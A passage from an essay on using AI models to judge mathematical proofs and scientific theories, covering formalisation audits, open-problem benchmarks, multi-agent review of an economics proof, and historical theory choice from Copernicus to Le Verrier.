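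Models have proved useful for finding such mismatches. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems that experts had translated into Lean. After the experts had reviewed the translations and believed them finished, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audited them and found mistakes in 11. For another 7, the models found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The translators checked these findings by hand.

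Unsolved problems would give the cleanest test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) set five AI systems 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and accepted only formally verified solutions. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. The benchmark measures whether models can find proofs, but its design could also test models as judges, by having them assess prose attempts before anyone formalises them.

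### Research without an answer key

Economic theorists do not yet routinely use proof checkers. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 one open problem, designing incentives to discourage grade inflation, and organised the work in three ways. In the first, Claude wrote a single careful proof. In the second, OpenAI's Codex tried to refute Claude's claims while Koren sorted through the objections. In the third, a team of agents could count a result as finished only after a reviewer agent approved it.

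Codex's attacks exposed three false claims, and the reviewer agent rejected one of the team's goals outright. The single careful proof looked the most finished of the three results but had been checked the least. None of the methods produced quite the kind of mechanism Koren had asked for, and such a mechanism may not exist.

Koren warns that the mathematics remains unverified. The judges caught some errors, but we don't know how many they missed, so we can't calculate a rate of false acceptance. Two of the runs arrived at the same unexpected formula, which makes Koren more confident in it, but Claude produced both, so they may share a mistake. Even if the proof were perfect, a proof checker couldn't establish whether its assumptions describe anything real about grading.

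Petrov and colleagues also found that a proof's appearance is a poor guide to its correctness. Models that failed to solve a contest problem often wrote elegant but incorrect proofs. Including these would have raised weak models' quality scores, so they compared only proofs that had passed a check for correctness. They measured narrow properties, such as how much of a proof a model can delete without changing the argument. They didn't rank correct proofs by overall quality, because mathematicians disagree about it and detail that helps a student may slow down an expert. A judge that is accurate about the narrow properties may therefore not tell us which proof a given reader should prefer.

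### Theories that scientists accepted before the decisive test

The history of science offers a reason for optimism about learned judgement. Scientists have often had to choose between theories long before anyone could test them decisively, and they have sometimes chosen well.

In the third century BC, Aristarchus proposed that the Earth moves around the Sun. If it does, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the course of a year. Nobody could detect this shift until Friedrich Bessel measured it in 1838, long after astronomers had accepted that the Earth moves. Accuracy alone could not have persuaded the early converts, because Copernicus's system of 1543 predicted the positions of the planets only about as well as Ptolemy's older one and, like Ptolemy's, it needed many small corrections. But it explained why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, which happens when the Earth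 overtakes them or they overtake the Earth. Ptolemy had to build this motion into his system separately for each planet.

Galileo's observation of the phases of Venus in 1610 ruled out Ptolemy's system, but not Tycho Brahe's, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth. To choose among the remaining systems, astronomers had to weigh considerations such as simplicity and fit with physics, which no one has turned into a procedure. They had learned how to do this from earlier examples and arguments. If people can learn this, there seems to be no reason in principle why a model couldn't.

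The same history suggests that rewarding a model for passing whichever check is easiest to obtain could teach it the wrong thing. A judge trained in 1543 to prefer the theory that predicted the planets more accurately would have had little reason to favour Copernicus. Labels can also be wrong for a long time. In 1815 William Prout suggested that the atomic weights of the elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's atomic weight of about 35.5 seemed to refute him for the rest of the century. Chemists then discovered that natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37.

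We also tend to remember the judgements that turned out well. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to predict an unknown planet, and astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he said it would be. He later explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, but the planet he proposed doesn't exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the irregularity in 1915. Someone reading each argument when Le Verrier made it would have had little basis for accepting one and rejecting the other. At best, a judge could have given each a sensible probability, and two cases are far too few to show whether those probabilities were sensible.

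It is hard to test whether a model has this kind of judgement. Current models' training data includes which theories were eventually accepted, so asking one to choose between Ptolemy and Copernicus tests its memory. A model trained only on text from before 1543 would avoid this problem, but it would have far less to learn from. Forecasts of events in the next few months can soon be checked reliably, but a model that does well on them may not do well on theories that take a century to test.
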